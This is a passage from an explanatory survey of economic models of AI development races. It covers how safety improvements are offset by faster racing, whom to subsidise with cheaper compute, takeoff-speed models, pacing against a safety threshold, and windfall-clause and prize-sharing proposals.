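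Better safety technology works differently because it makes only safety cheaper. Doubling A at a price of 1 and θ = 1.5 raises survival from 76% to 82%. Survival would have risen to 87% if developers had not changed their spending, so the offset share is about 0.4. Part of the loss comes from developers spending about a fifth less on safety, which is crowding out, and the rest is risk compensation. The offset share falls with the safety tax, to about 0.3 at θ = 1 and 0.2 at θ = 0.5.

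In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that if safety needs a growing share of computing power as systems become more capable, making computing power more expensive is likely to improve safety. This is a version of the argument for slowing down AI development.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at a critical number of firms. Extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School (2026), where two of the three economists work. A general limit on computing power could therefore make a market with few firms less safe.

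### Subsidising only one developer

If d is above zero, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the subsidiser wishes. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the subsidised one can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, because the recipient still has a serious rival, which may neglect safety to keep up.

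Jensen and colleagues also compared a half-price subsidy for a developer that is twice as productive at performance with the same subsidy for its rival. When θ is moderately high, subsidizing the more productive developer is best because its wider lead reduces the pressure on it. At still higher values, subsidizing neither is best, though subsidizing the more productive developer is still better than subsidizing its rival.

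If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the less productive developer is better. Both are then willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap between them would push the one behind to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it matters less whether the one behind cuts corners, and helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

### When one developer thinks safety is easy

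Two developers with the same technology can still disagree about A. One that believes A is high thinks a little work will make its system safe. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes A is low, because it then expects safety to take a lot of work.

In the numerical example, the true value of A is 10. One developer knows this, but its rival believes A is higher. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and one of the two developers gets computing power at half price. Giving the discount to the rival can be better for safety if the rival overestimates A only moderately. If its estimate is so high that it thinks safety is trivially easy, giving the discount to the safety-conscious developer is always better.

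The next table gives survival probabilities for four beliefs.

| Rival's belief about A | No subsidy | Safety-conscious developer pays half | Rival pays half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 90.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| 20 | 88.4% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 69.5% | 74.1% | 71.9% |
| 10,000 | 56.2% | 63.5% | 55.2% |

*Calculated from the model as an illustration, with α = 1, β = 0.5, θ = 0, d = 0 and a full price of 0.05.*

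When the rival believes A is 20, it hardly matters who gets the subsidy. The rival's system is more dangerous, but the rival still puts enough of the extra computing power into safety to make the subsidy worthwhile. When the rival believes A is 1,000, it puts only about 2% of the extra computing power into safety and the rest into performance, while the safety-conscious developer puts 19% into safety.

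In the last row, subsidising the rival is worse than doing nothing. The rival's system becomes a little safer, but the rival's chance of winning rises from 51% to 60%, and it is still by far the more dangerous winner.

A recipient can therefore put the same help mostly into speed or partly into safety, depending on what it believes about the danger, even if it knows exactly how capable its rival is. Correcting the rival's belief would raise survival far more than either subsidy would, from 56% to 90% in the last row.

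*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* suggests attaching conditions to the subsidy, such as limiting the discount to developers that pass a safety audit. Jensen thinks this would probably work much better than changing prices alone. Suppose the rival in the last row pays half price only for the computing power it uses on safety. Survival then rises to about 60% instead of falling to 55%. But the same computing power can be used for safety or performance, so the supplier would have to check how the developer used it.

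### When one developer fears disaster more

A developer can also be safety-conscious because it expects to lose more in a disaster (a higher d). In that case, subsidising its less fearful rival is often better.

*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, part of Jensen's online series on modelling AI governance, analyzes two cases in which either developer can cause a disaster, both with α = β = 0.5. Raising the price either developer pays makes disaster more likely when θ = 0.5 and less likely when θ = 1.5. In both cases, the outcome is safer if the more fearful developer pays the higher price.

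This happens because the less fearful developer gives up a lot of safety to stay competitive when it falls behind, while the more fearful one gives up less. Subsidizing the less fearful developer therefore relieves competitive pressure where it reduces safety most. Jensen found the same result when the more fearful developer was also better at producing safety, and said it went against his intuition.

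However, if the more fearful developer is also better at producing performance, it should pay the lower price over a middle range of θ. This range shrinks as the difference in fear grows. Jensen suspects that the general result depends on assuming that a developer never gives up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team that knows it can't win stops competing and causes no danger.

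### When each developer thinks its rival is less safe

A developer may be realistic about its own system and still rush because it thinks its rival's system is more dangerous. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this extra incentive to rush the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a disaster times the difference between the developer's estimates of the two systems' chances of being safe.

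In Tan's race, the winner takes everything and a disaster harms both sides equally. If a developer thinks both systems are equally safe, the severity of a disaster doesn't affect whether it deploys first, since it would face the same risk if its rival did. If it thinks its own system is safer, the prospect of a worse disaster makes it deploy sooner.

Suppose deployment costs 10 and a developer gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 80%. If a disaster costs 50, going first is worthwhile if the technology is worth at least 5.6. If a disaster costs 100, going first is worthwhile even if the technology is worth nothing. If the developer gave both systems a 90% chance of being safe, the technology would have to be worth 11.1, whether a disaster costs 50 or 100.

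If a developer is right that its rival is less safe, deploying first may reduce the danger. But two rivals can each believe the other is less safe, and at least one must be wrong. Both then have a reason to deploy early, after less safety research.

In one version of the race studied by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm fears that its rival sees no danger at all and may never stop. When each has little confidence that the other would ever stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate confidence, both may stop immediately or race until disaster. When confidence is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

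### How far the results can be trusted

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with a general formula, so they simulated it. Their program starts with a guess about each developer's spending, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the best response to the other developer's last choice until neither changes. They tested each claim at a limited number of parameter values and accepted it if it held at all of them. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results.

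The price condition has firmer support than the claims about whom to subsidise. For two identical developers, it follows directly from the equilibrium equations if θ is not negative and α is at most 0.5, as in the first table. The results on unequal developers depend much more on the model's details. For example, the claim that it is better to help the safety-conscious developer when its rival thinks safety is trivial fails if the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster.

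The model also assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. If they want more capable systems for their own sake, a large subsidy to one of them might not bring the risk close to zero. The model further assumes that each developer knows exactly what the other believes, makes a single choice and cannot leave the race.

The largest gap is the values of α, β and θ, which the model cannot supply. Experiments support the formula for performance, since neural networks tend to improve this way as computing power increases. There is much less research on safety. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew. If avoiding disaster followed the same pattern, cheaper computing power might make a race safer. But a chatbot's harmlessness is weak evidence about how hard it would be to secure a much more powerful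 system.

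## Racing through an AI takeoff: models of 2026 in which speed is the risky choice

In most of the races described so far, rivals choose how powerful a system to build, and safety technology does not depend on how long they take. In three economic models from 2026, rivals choose how fast to move, and moving faster is more dangerous. In two of these models, slowing down gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, so better safety research also changes how much developers gain by waiting. This can lead them to speed up or slow down, depending on the circumstances.

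Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI labs going through a takeoff, the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan found that more productive safety research makes the labs race faster, but they still keep most of the safety gain.

### Speed and safety knowledge

Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. The lab chooses what share x to put into capability research and keeps it fixed throughout the takeoff. Its total computing power K doubles every six months whatever it does.

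Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end:

Pace of capability = φ(F) × √(xK)

Hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The factor φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the takeoff because more capable AI helps with the work. The hazard comes from using a system of capability F, h(F), and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet, k(F). Both dangers shrink as safety knowledge, S, grows. A year of learning at the baseline rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36.

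A lab's pace grows with the square root of its computing power, so doubling the pace takes four times as much computing power. A slower lab also has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Cutting research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

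### What a month of delay is worth

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the reduction in cumulative hazard from finishing the takeoff one month later. When labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, V is 8.3%. If they all slowed down enough to finish a month later, cumulative hazard would fall from about 1.39 to 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

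A delay lets the labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, which removes 10.8 points of hazard per month in the baseline. But the labs also spend longer with dangerous systems in use, which adds back 2.6 points.

A racing lab compares the value of a month with what it would lose by waiting. Suppose one of three equal labs finishes a month earlier than it otherwise would.

- It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth 0.25% of that payoff.
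- Its chance of winning the commercial prize for leadership rises by about 1.7 percentage points, from one in three. The prize is worth one and a half times the lab's expected payoff, so this gain is worth 2.5%.
- The industry's cumulative hazard rises by only V/3, because each lab contributes a third of the total and the other two haven't changed their speed.

The gains add up to 2.75%, so the lab will wait only if V/3 is at least that much, which means that V has to be at least 8.25%. Gan rounds this hurdle to 8.3% a month. For N labs, the general condition for a racing equilibrium is:

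V = Nδ + m(N − 1)π

Here δ is the monthly discount rate, m is how decisive each month of lead is in the contest, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The contest has the difference form. When m is 0.075, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab can gain a lead by going faster. The labs all slow down together, so the full value V counts. Their joint payoff is highest if they accept another month of delay whenever V is at least δ, or 0.25%, which is a thirty-third of the threshold when they race. In the baseline, the labs then put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%.

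### Making safety research more productive

Gan then changed the safety yield, the amount of safety knowledge a month of research adds, and kept the rest of the technology and the contest the same. With a 25% higher yield, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs did not change their speed. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%.

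| Safety yield, relative to baseline | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share the labs choose | Risk after the response | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 0.29 |

*Results from Gan's model.*

Across these higher yields, the labs lose between 26% and 34% of the safety gain by racing faster. None of this loss comes from crowding out, because safety always gets 5% of the computing power.

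The offset is partial because the discovery reduces cumulative hazard much more than it reduces V, the value of a month. At the old speed, a 25% higher yield cuts cumulative hazard by 28%, while V, calculated from the model's equations, falls by only about 7%, from 8.25% to 7.7%. V falls so little because each month of waiting now brings more safety knowledge, which nearly makes up for there being less hazard left to remove.

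This resembles the earlier case of repairing a flaw common to every version of a system. Even the fastest lab spends more than 14 months in the takeoff, so it also benefits from better safety research. Most of the improvement therefore gives the labs no reason to change speed.

The small fall in V does give them a reason to speed up, because their hurdle is still 8.25%. As they speed up, V rises, and it returns to the hurdle when research reaches 61%. In the earlier difference contest, where the proportional loss of survival was constant, no such rise stopped the rivals before they reached the performance ceiling. Raising research from 50% to 61% also shortens the takeoff by only about five weeks.

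When the yield doubles, the labs use 95% of their computing power. That is all that is left after safety, so they can't go any faster, which limits how much of the gain they can undo.

Even without a race, labs under a common rule compensate, as a single developer does. When the yield rises by a quarter, the best common rule raises the research share from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the risk falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

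### When better safety slows the race

A lower safety yield also makes the labs race faster. At three quarters of the baseline yield, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research and the risk is 89%.

Suppose the labs start at 95% and safety research improves to the baseline. If they stayed at 95%, the risk would fall from 89% to 81%. Instead they cut research to 50%, and the risk falls further, to 75%. The offset share, calculated from Gan's figures, is about −0.8, so the change in behaviour nearly doubles the benefit of the discovery.

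If safety researchers learned nothing over time, waiting would only prolong the danger. In the baseline, V would then be negative at every speed, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. As research becomes more productive, waiting becomes worthwhile and V rises. Beyond some point V falls again, because safety knowledge has already removed most of the danger. At the racing speed, V happens to peak close to the baseline yield of safety research, so labs slow down as the yield rises to that peak and speed up as it rises further.

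Nobody knows which side of the peak real safety research is on. If a month of delay currently achieves very little because researchers don't know how to use it, a better research method could strengthen the case for waiting.

### Where the numbers come from

All these percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. Several of the inputs come from a worked example published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI.

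| Origin | Inputs |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's scenario | Three companies; an 18-month takeoff; a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed; a 40% risk if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it |
| Assumed | 50% of computing power for capability research and 5% for safety at full speed; computing power doubling every six months; a discount rate of 3% a year; a prize worth half of what the labs have at stake; half of the hazard coming from systems already in use; three quarters of the hazard falling in the second half of the capability scale |
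| Fitted | The safety yield, to match the 40% risk; the size of the hazard, to match the 75% risk; the decisiveness of the contest, to make racing labs choose 50% research |

*Main inputs to Gan's baseline.*

Gan therefore built the experiment's starting point, with research at 50% and risk at 75%, into the model. The racing hurdle is 8.3% because that is the value of a month at the imposed speed. The fitted decisiveness accounts for whatever part of the hurdle discounting and the shared hazard cannot explain, so it doesn't measure how much a head start is worth to an AI company.

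The safety yield is also uncertain. To fit it, Gan treated the 40% scenario as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues. The AI Futures Project was describing a system of regulation, so treating it as a pause is a further assumption.

Many readers will think a 75% risk at full speed is too high. Gan repeated the main analysis with a 25% risk, which lowers both the value of a month and the racing hurdle to 1.7%. The paper doesn't vary the safety yield in that case, but its equations can be used to do so. With a yield 1.25 times as high, the labs again go to about 61% research, and the risk falls from 25% to 20% instead of 19%. The offset share, a little under a quarter, hardly changes because scaling down the whole hazard and refitting the contest to the same speed leaves the labs' decision almost the same.

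The composition of the hazard matters more than its overall size. If more of the hazard comes from systems in use, delay adds more exposure and V can fall as labs speed up. The model also includes no hazard after the takeoff ends, so a faster takeoff has no later consequences. A lab also can't change speed partway through if it learns something new or sees a rival pull ahead.

### Where the race has no equilibrium

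Some changes to the inputs make the 50% race impossible. Gan found that no value of decisiveness makes 50% research an equilibrium in any of these cases:

- the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months
- the full-speed risk of catastrophe is below about 11.8%
- the risk after the 12-month pause is above about 49%
- systems already in use account for more than about 79% of the hazard.

A short takeoff concentrates the same 75% risk in fewer months, so each month with a dangerous system in use carries more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, this extra exposure cancels 6.4 points of the benefit of delay, compared with 2.6 in the baseline. V then peaks at 16% research and falls beyond it. A lab at 50% would not stay there, because it would be at the worst point nearby and could do better by either slowing almost to a stop or racing at the limit.

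The low-risk case fails for a different reason. A month at 50% research is worth less than 0.75%, the threshold the three labs would have without a contest. They would go faster than 50% even if speed did not improve their chance of winning.

In these cases the model can't be fitted to the assumed speed, but labs can still race at another speed. If decisiveness stays at its baseline, labs facing a takeoff of nine or 12 months race at a speed of 95%. But at half the baseline safety yield, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same speed. The model therefore gives no offset share for an improvement that starts from a yield that low.

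### More firms in the race

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller share of the total hazard. Going from two labs to four raises the hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% a month, the share of computing power each lab puts into capability research from 11% to the 95% limit, and the risk from 53% to 81%.

These figures assume that the industry's hazard at a common speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, research shares can fall as labs enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

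The number of labs also affects compensation. Four labs already at the limit can't respond to better safety research by going faster, so they keep the whole improvement. According to the model's equations, a yield 1.25 times as high lowers their risk from 81% to 72%. That is still higher than the risk for the three labs, which falls to 66%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get a similar result about the number of firms. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed and the risk of disaster rises. In Gan's model, a new lab adds its own computing power rather than taking a share of a fixed total.

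When there are more firms than the critical number, extra resources increase the risk and reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda, one of the three, explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's disaster even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

The change in the effect of extra resources resembles risk compensation, but firms can spend those resources directly on speed. Neither the paper's abstract nor the article reports what happens when better safety technology makes each unit of safety spending more effective.

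The two models give different impressions of what one careful firm can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious public project could have a similar effect on private firms. In Gan's baseline, when one lab drops to 0.06% research, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, only about a quarter of the reduction from holding all three labs to 0.06%. If the prize were smaller than in the baseline, rivals would instead speed up after a small cut by one lab.

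### Keeping pace with a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe speed without government intervention. Its background is a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow capability development so that safety research can catch up.

Unlike the labs in Gan's model, these firms can change speed at any time, and each sees what the other is doing. Their speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1. A safety threshold advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm moves above it, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the firm's distance from the threshold, and a disaster ends the profits of both. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

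Suppose the firms are level at the threshold and the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above it. If both race, their profits grow faster than if both advance at the safe speed g. The difference in growth is (1 − g)(α − β), but racing exposes them to the hazard λ. Both prefer the safe speed when λ is greater than that difference.

Firms that prefer to keep pace with the threshold may still end up racing. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so racing is an equilibrium whenever λ is no higher than (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, the firms may either race or keep pace with the threshold, depending on what each expects the other to do.

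The table shows the effects of two kinds of safety improvement when α is 2 and β is 1, the values in the paper's examples.

| Case | Hazard above the threshold (λ) | Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower and upper cutoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Hazard halves | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing only |
| Safety advances faster | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.8 | Pacing only |

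*Calculated as an illustration. Pacing means advancing together along the threshold.*

If both firms start out pacing, neither is beyond the threshold and they face no risk, so a discovery that halves the danger of going beyond it has no direct benefit. But permanent pacing stops being an equilibrium, because either firm can now do better by racing, whatever its rival does. If both race, a disaster is certain to happen eventually, so the offset share has no finite value. If the firms were already racing, the same discovery would halve the hazard they face.

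Faster safety progress favours pacing, even though it too makes racing less dangerous. Firms that keep pace with a faster-moving threshold give up less growth, and this affects their decision more than the reduced danger does, provided the hazard doesn't rise ever more steeply with distance from the threshold. But if the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises gradually, firms may still race however close g comes to 1.

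A sudden jump in the threshold can also restore restraint. Firms that are level with each other but far above the threshold may prefer to keep racing, because they would have to pause for a long time before they were safe, losing growth and facing the hazard throughout. If the jump leaves them only slightly above it, pausing becomes worthwhile.

In the starting case of the table, with a discount rate of 3, the turning point is about 0.06 above the threshold, assuming each firm expects the other to pause whenever pausing is worthwhile. Two firms 0.1 above the threshold would race. A discovery that raised the threshold by 0.05 would leave them only 0.05 above it, so they would pause until safety caught up and then keep pace with it. Their remaining risk of disaster would be about 9%, whereas without the discovery they would have raced until disaster struck. Two firms already keeping pace with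 safety would instead respond to the same discovery by racing to the higher threshold, at no risk, and then returning to the safe speed.

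## Winner-take-all prizes and shared prizes

If competition leads developers to trade safety for performance, one possible remedy is to share the prize so that they have less to compete for. In most of the models, sharing lowers the risk of disaster, but it often also means that developers keep less of each safety gain. Competitors with less at stake hold back more on performance, so they have more room to increase it when the technology becomes safer.

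The phrase "winner-take-all" also conflates decisiveness with enmity. A sprint can be decisive, with a hundredth of a second settling the result, even if losing matters little because the silver medal pays nearly as much as the gold. A lottery with a single prize leaves the losers with nothing, but it isn't decisive because effort doesn't improve anyone's odds.

### How much risk the prize creates

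In the ratio contest without a performance ceiling, two equal rivals have a survival probability of e^(−ηr/2), where η is enmity and r is decisiveness. With r = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises survival from 0.61 to 0.78, and halving decisiveness instead has the same effect. The offset share stays at 1 in both cases.

Sharing usually takes something from the winner. Suppose the winner gives the loser a third of the prize. The loser then has half as much as the winner, so enmity is 0.5. The prize is no bigger, but each rival's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.39 because the rivals are more likely to survive.

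Sharing the prize improves safety less when rivals are close and the race is very decisive. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at full safety. Two equal teams therefore choose no safety unless enmity is exactly zero.

Gan varied how decisive the contest among three AI labs is in the takeoff model. In the baseline, the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. When the contest is half as decisive, the research share falls to 8% and the risk to 49%. When it is twice as decisive, the research share rises to its limit of 95% and the risk to 81%. If speed earns no prize at all, the research share falls to 0.33%, the takeoff lasts 55 months instead of 18, and the risk is 12%.

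A smaller prize has a similar effect here to a less decisive contest. In the baseline, the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. Cutting the prize so that the winner ends up with only twice as much as a loser also lowers the risk to 49%.

The prize is only one cause of the race. Without any reward for speed, the risk is still about twice the 6% that the labs would run under a common rule, because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard. Gan calculates that removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but only 39% if each lab first has to count all the hazard from its own research. The two causes multiply each other, so the prize's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. The average over the two orders is 65%, and it drops to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

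### Why sharing can increase the offset share

The next table shows what happens in the same model when safety research becomes 25% more productive.

| Contest | Risk before | Risk if labs kept their speed | Risk after they respond | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as decisive | 81% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Baseline | 75% | 63% | 66% | 0.26 |
| Half as decisive | 49% | 33% | 42% | 0.6 |
| No reward for speed | 12% | 6% | 10% | 0.7 |

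*Partly Gan's results and partly calculated from the model's equations as an illustration.*

Labs undo more of the safety gain when the contest is weaker. In the top row, they are already going as fast as they can, so they can't speed up in response. In the bottom row, they are moving very slowly, and the discovery removes much of their reason to go slowly. Gan found that a 10% rise in the productivity of safety research lowers the value of another month's delay by only 2% at the racing speed, but by a third at the slow pace under a common rule. Slow labs already have a lot of safety knowledge by the time they reach the dangerous stages, so with better research, another month's delay would remove little hazard.

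A performance ceiling produces the same pattern in the ratio contest. With a ceiling of 2 and decisiveness of 1, rivals with an enmity of 1 reach the ceiling when safety technology (A) is 4, and rivals with an enmity of 0.5 reach it when A is 8. If a discovery raises A from 4 to 8, the hostile pair keeps the whole gain as safety, and its survival probability rises from 0.61 to 0.78. The pair with lower enmity uses the whole gain to double its performance, and its survival probability stays at 0.78. Sharing the prize raises the offset share from 0 to 1, but the pair that shares is no worse off than the hostile pair. In Safety Not Guaranteed, states with low enmity likewise held back over a range of danger in which hostile states had already deployed at full power.

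The pattern has exceptions:

- In the race of Emery-Xu and colleagues with a linear tradeoff between safety and performance, cheaper safety has an offset share of zero whatever the enmity. With the curved tradeoff, halving enmity from 0.9 to 0.45 raises the offset share from about 0.2 to 0.3.
- In the difference contest with decisiveness of 2, rivals leap from zero performance to the ceiling when A passes 1 if enmity is 1, and when A passes 2 if enmity is 0.5. A discovery that raises A from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore sets off the hostile pair and leaves the other pair at zero. One that raises A from 1.5 to 2.5 makes the hostile pair safer and sets off the other.
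- If sharing is complete and performance is useful only for winning, nobody has a reason to compete, so rivals have no use for the extra performance that a discovery makes available. But developers may want performance for its own sake, as Trammell's single developer did.

In all of these examples, the rivals are in no more danger with a shared prize than with a winner-take-all prize, both before and after the discovery. A high offset share is therefore a poor argument against sharing the prize.

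### The windfall clause

Under the windfall clause that Guest and colleagues recommended, a company promises in advance to share any extreme profits it makes from AI. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause* and suggested that the promise should become costly only when a company's annual profits exceed roughly 1% of the world's economic output. Their main aim was to spread the wealth from AI, not to make its development safer.

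Bova and colleagues asked whether such a promise would also calm the race. They added it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, concentrating on the case in which firms know each other's capability. The winner donates a share τ of the prize to good causes. Firms may not value those causes as much as their own profits, so the model includes a "donation enmity", written δ here. It is 0 if a firm considers the donation as good as winning and keeping the money, and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are:

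Winner: 1 − τδ

Loser: (1 − τ)(1 − η) + τ(1 − δ)

What matters for behaviour is how the loser's payoff compares with the winner's. The firms therefore act as if enmity had fallen from η to:

Effective enmity = η(1 − τ)/(1 − τδ)

Suppose enmity is 0.5, donation enmity is 0.2 and the firms pledge half the prize. The winner's payoff drops from 1 to 0.9, the loser's rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and effective enmity falls to 0.28. A firm with a lead of 0.2 then raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The pledge also raises its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.65. If the firms pledge the whole prize, effective enmity is zero and the leader chooses full safety.

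Each firm would still prefer the others to make the promise. Bova and colleagues therefore make the clause take effect only if every firm signs, so a firm has to compare a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has.

In the model, firms sign an early clause before they know who is ahead. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 2, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23%. Pledging the whole prize brings the risk to zero, and firms gain from doing so if donation enmity is below about 0.4. With five firms, the risk without a clause is 45%, and the limit rises to 0.67 because firms gain more from ending a more dangerous race. They would then sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than have it donated.

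Some of this willingness to sign is unrelated to safety. In the model, every firm benefits in full from the donation, whichever firm makes it, so two firms with a donation enmity below 0.25 would sign even if their race were already perfectly safe. This part of the incentive disappears if firms care little about what the money does for other people.

A late clause, which firms sign once they know each other's capability, can be smaller. The leader's best choice is the smallest pledge that gets it to full safety. With a donation enmity of 0.2, a leader that would otherwise choose a safety of 0.4 would pledge 65% of the prize and raise its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.87. A leader that would be fully safe anyway gains nothing by signing.

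An early clause may be less credible than Bova and colleagues conclude. They argue that firms would seldom want to leave it once they learned their positions in the race, but their own equations imply that the leader often would. In the same two-firm race, with the whole prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader's payoff under the clause is 0.8, so the leader would rather have no clause whenever it would choose a safety above 0.8 without one. This happens when its lead is more than 0.4, which is the case in 64% of races. These are the safer races, so losing the clause in them does less harm, but holding a successful firm to its promise still requires a court or some other authority.

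### Evasion, control and rivals who refuse

A company with a windfall could keep trillions of dollars by finding a loophole in the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues propose drafting it to cover a signatory's parent company and subsidiaries, and to count the proceeds as profit if the signatory sells its AI. They also suggest giving the organisation that distributes the money an ownership stake in the company, or access to any AI that might help the company in court. They admit that these measures may not be enough, since the company would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might be able to bribe or threaten officials.

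The competitors may want something else more than profit. The clause shares out money but, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, leaves control of the technology with whoever built it. A share of the profits may hardly reduce the enmity of a state that fears domination by its rival, or of a company founder who wants to shape the future.

The essay *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause could even make the prize bigger. Chief executives normally control only a small part of their company's profits, but they might control half if they can choose where the donations go. Many have strong political views, and a losing chief executive would see a rival spend a fortune on causes he opposes. He would also gain less from any shares he owned in the winner.

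The payoffs above can represent this if the winner and loser value the donation differently. Suppose the winner values its chosen causes as much as its own profits, but the loser's donation enmity is 0.8. If half the prize is pledged and enmity is otherwise 0.5, effective enmity rises to 0.65, and a leader ahead by 0.2 lowers its safety from 0.4 to 0.31.

The essay's remedy is for all firms to agree in advance on the same beneficiaries. A reader replied that the designs in the original report already send the money to a trust outside the developer's control. The essay's author, who knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust, answered that the criticism was of how firms seemed likely to apply the idea.

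Some rivals may also refuse to sign. In the earlier example with half the prize pledged, if only one of two firms signs, effective enmity still falls from 0.5 to 0.44 for the signatory and to 0.35 for its rival. A one-sided promise is therefore of some use in the model, but the firm that refuses gains more from it than the firm that signs. Making the clause depend on everyone's signature removes this temptation to refuse, but it also lets a single firm block the clause.

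Investors may also prefer companies that have not signed, which would leave the more public-spirited ones short of money. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this a serious concern and tentatively suggest letting signatories donate shares instead of cash, so that these companies can still offer new investors a prior claim on the windfall. They think the clause might not be worth pursuing if it created perverse incentives that no design could avoid.

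*The Windfall Clause* predicts that companies will be most willing to sign a pledge to share windfall profits while those profits still look remote. At that stage the pledge costs little in expectation and may improve relations with employees, customers and governments. Signing becomes expensive once a company expects a windfall.

### Sharing between states

How much would the winner have to share? In Tan's model of two states racing to deploy, a state goes first once the technology is valuable enough to make leading better than following. If deployment costs I, the system has a probability π of being safe and the follower gets a share S of the technology's value, that point is:

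I/((1 − 2S)π)

Raising S, the follower's share of the technology's value, makes both states wait for a more valuable technology. Tan calculates the share at which they would wait exactly as long as a planner who counted the losses of both. With a deployment cost of 10, a 90% chance of safety and a disaster that costs each state 50, that share is a quarter. Neither state then deploys until the technology is worth 22, compared with 11 if the winner takes everything. If a disaster costs each state 100, the share rises to a third. With equal shares, neither state wants to go first, however valuable the technology becomes.

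Better safety technology reduces the share needed. If the chance of safety rises to 95% and a disaster causes a loss of 50, a sixth is enough. A treaty that still set the share at a quarter would make both states wait longer than the planner would. Tan thinks it is better to share too much than too little, because the losses from delay are recoverable and a catastrophe may not be.

Tan also recommends combining sharing with inspection. A state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. A guaranteed share makes it easier to let the rival go first.

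Two reports from 2025 discuss sharing the benefits of AI more broadly. One of them, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists it among the ways nations might race less, but favours soft commitments because hard ones are probably not technically feasible. Soft commitments offer weak protection in these models because the winner has a strong incentive to keep the prize after winning.

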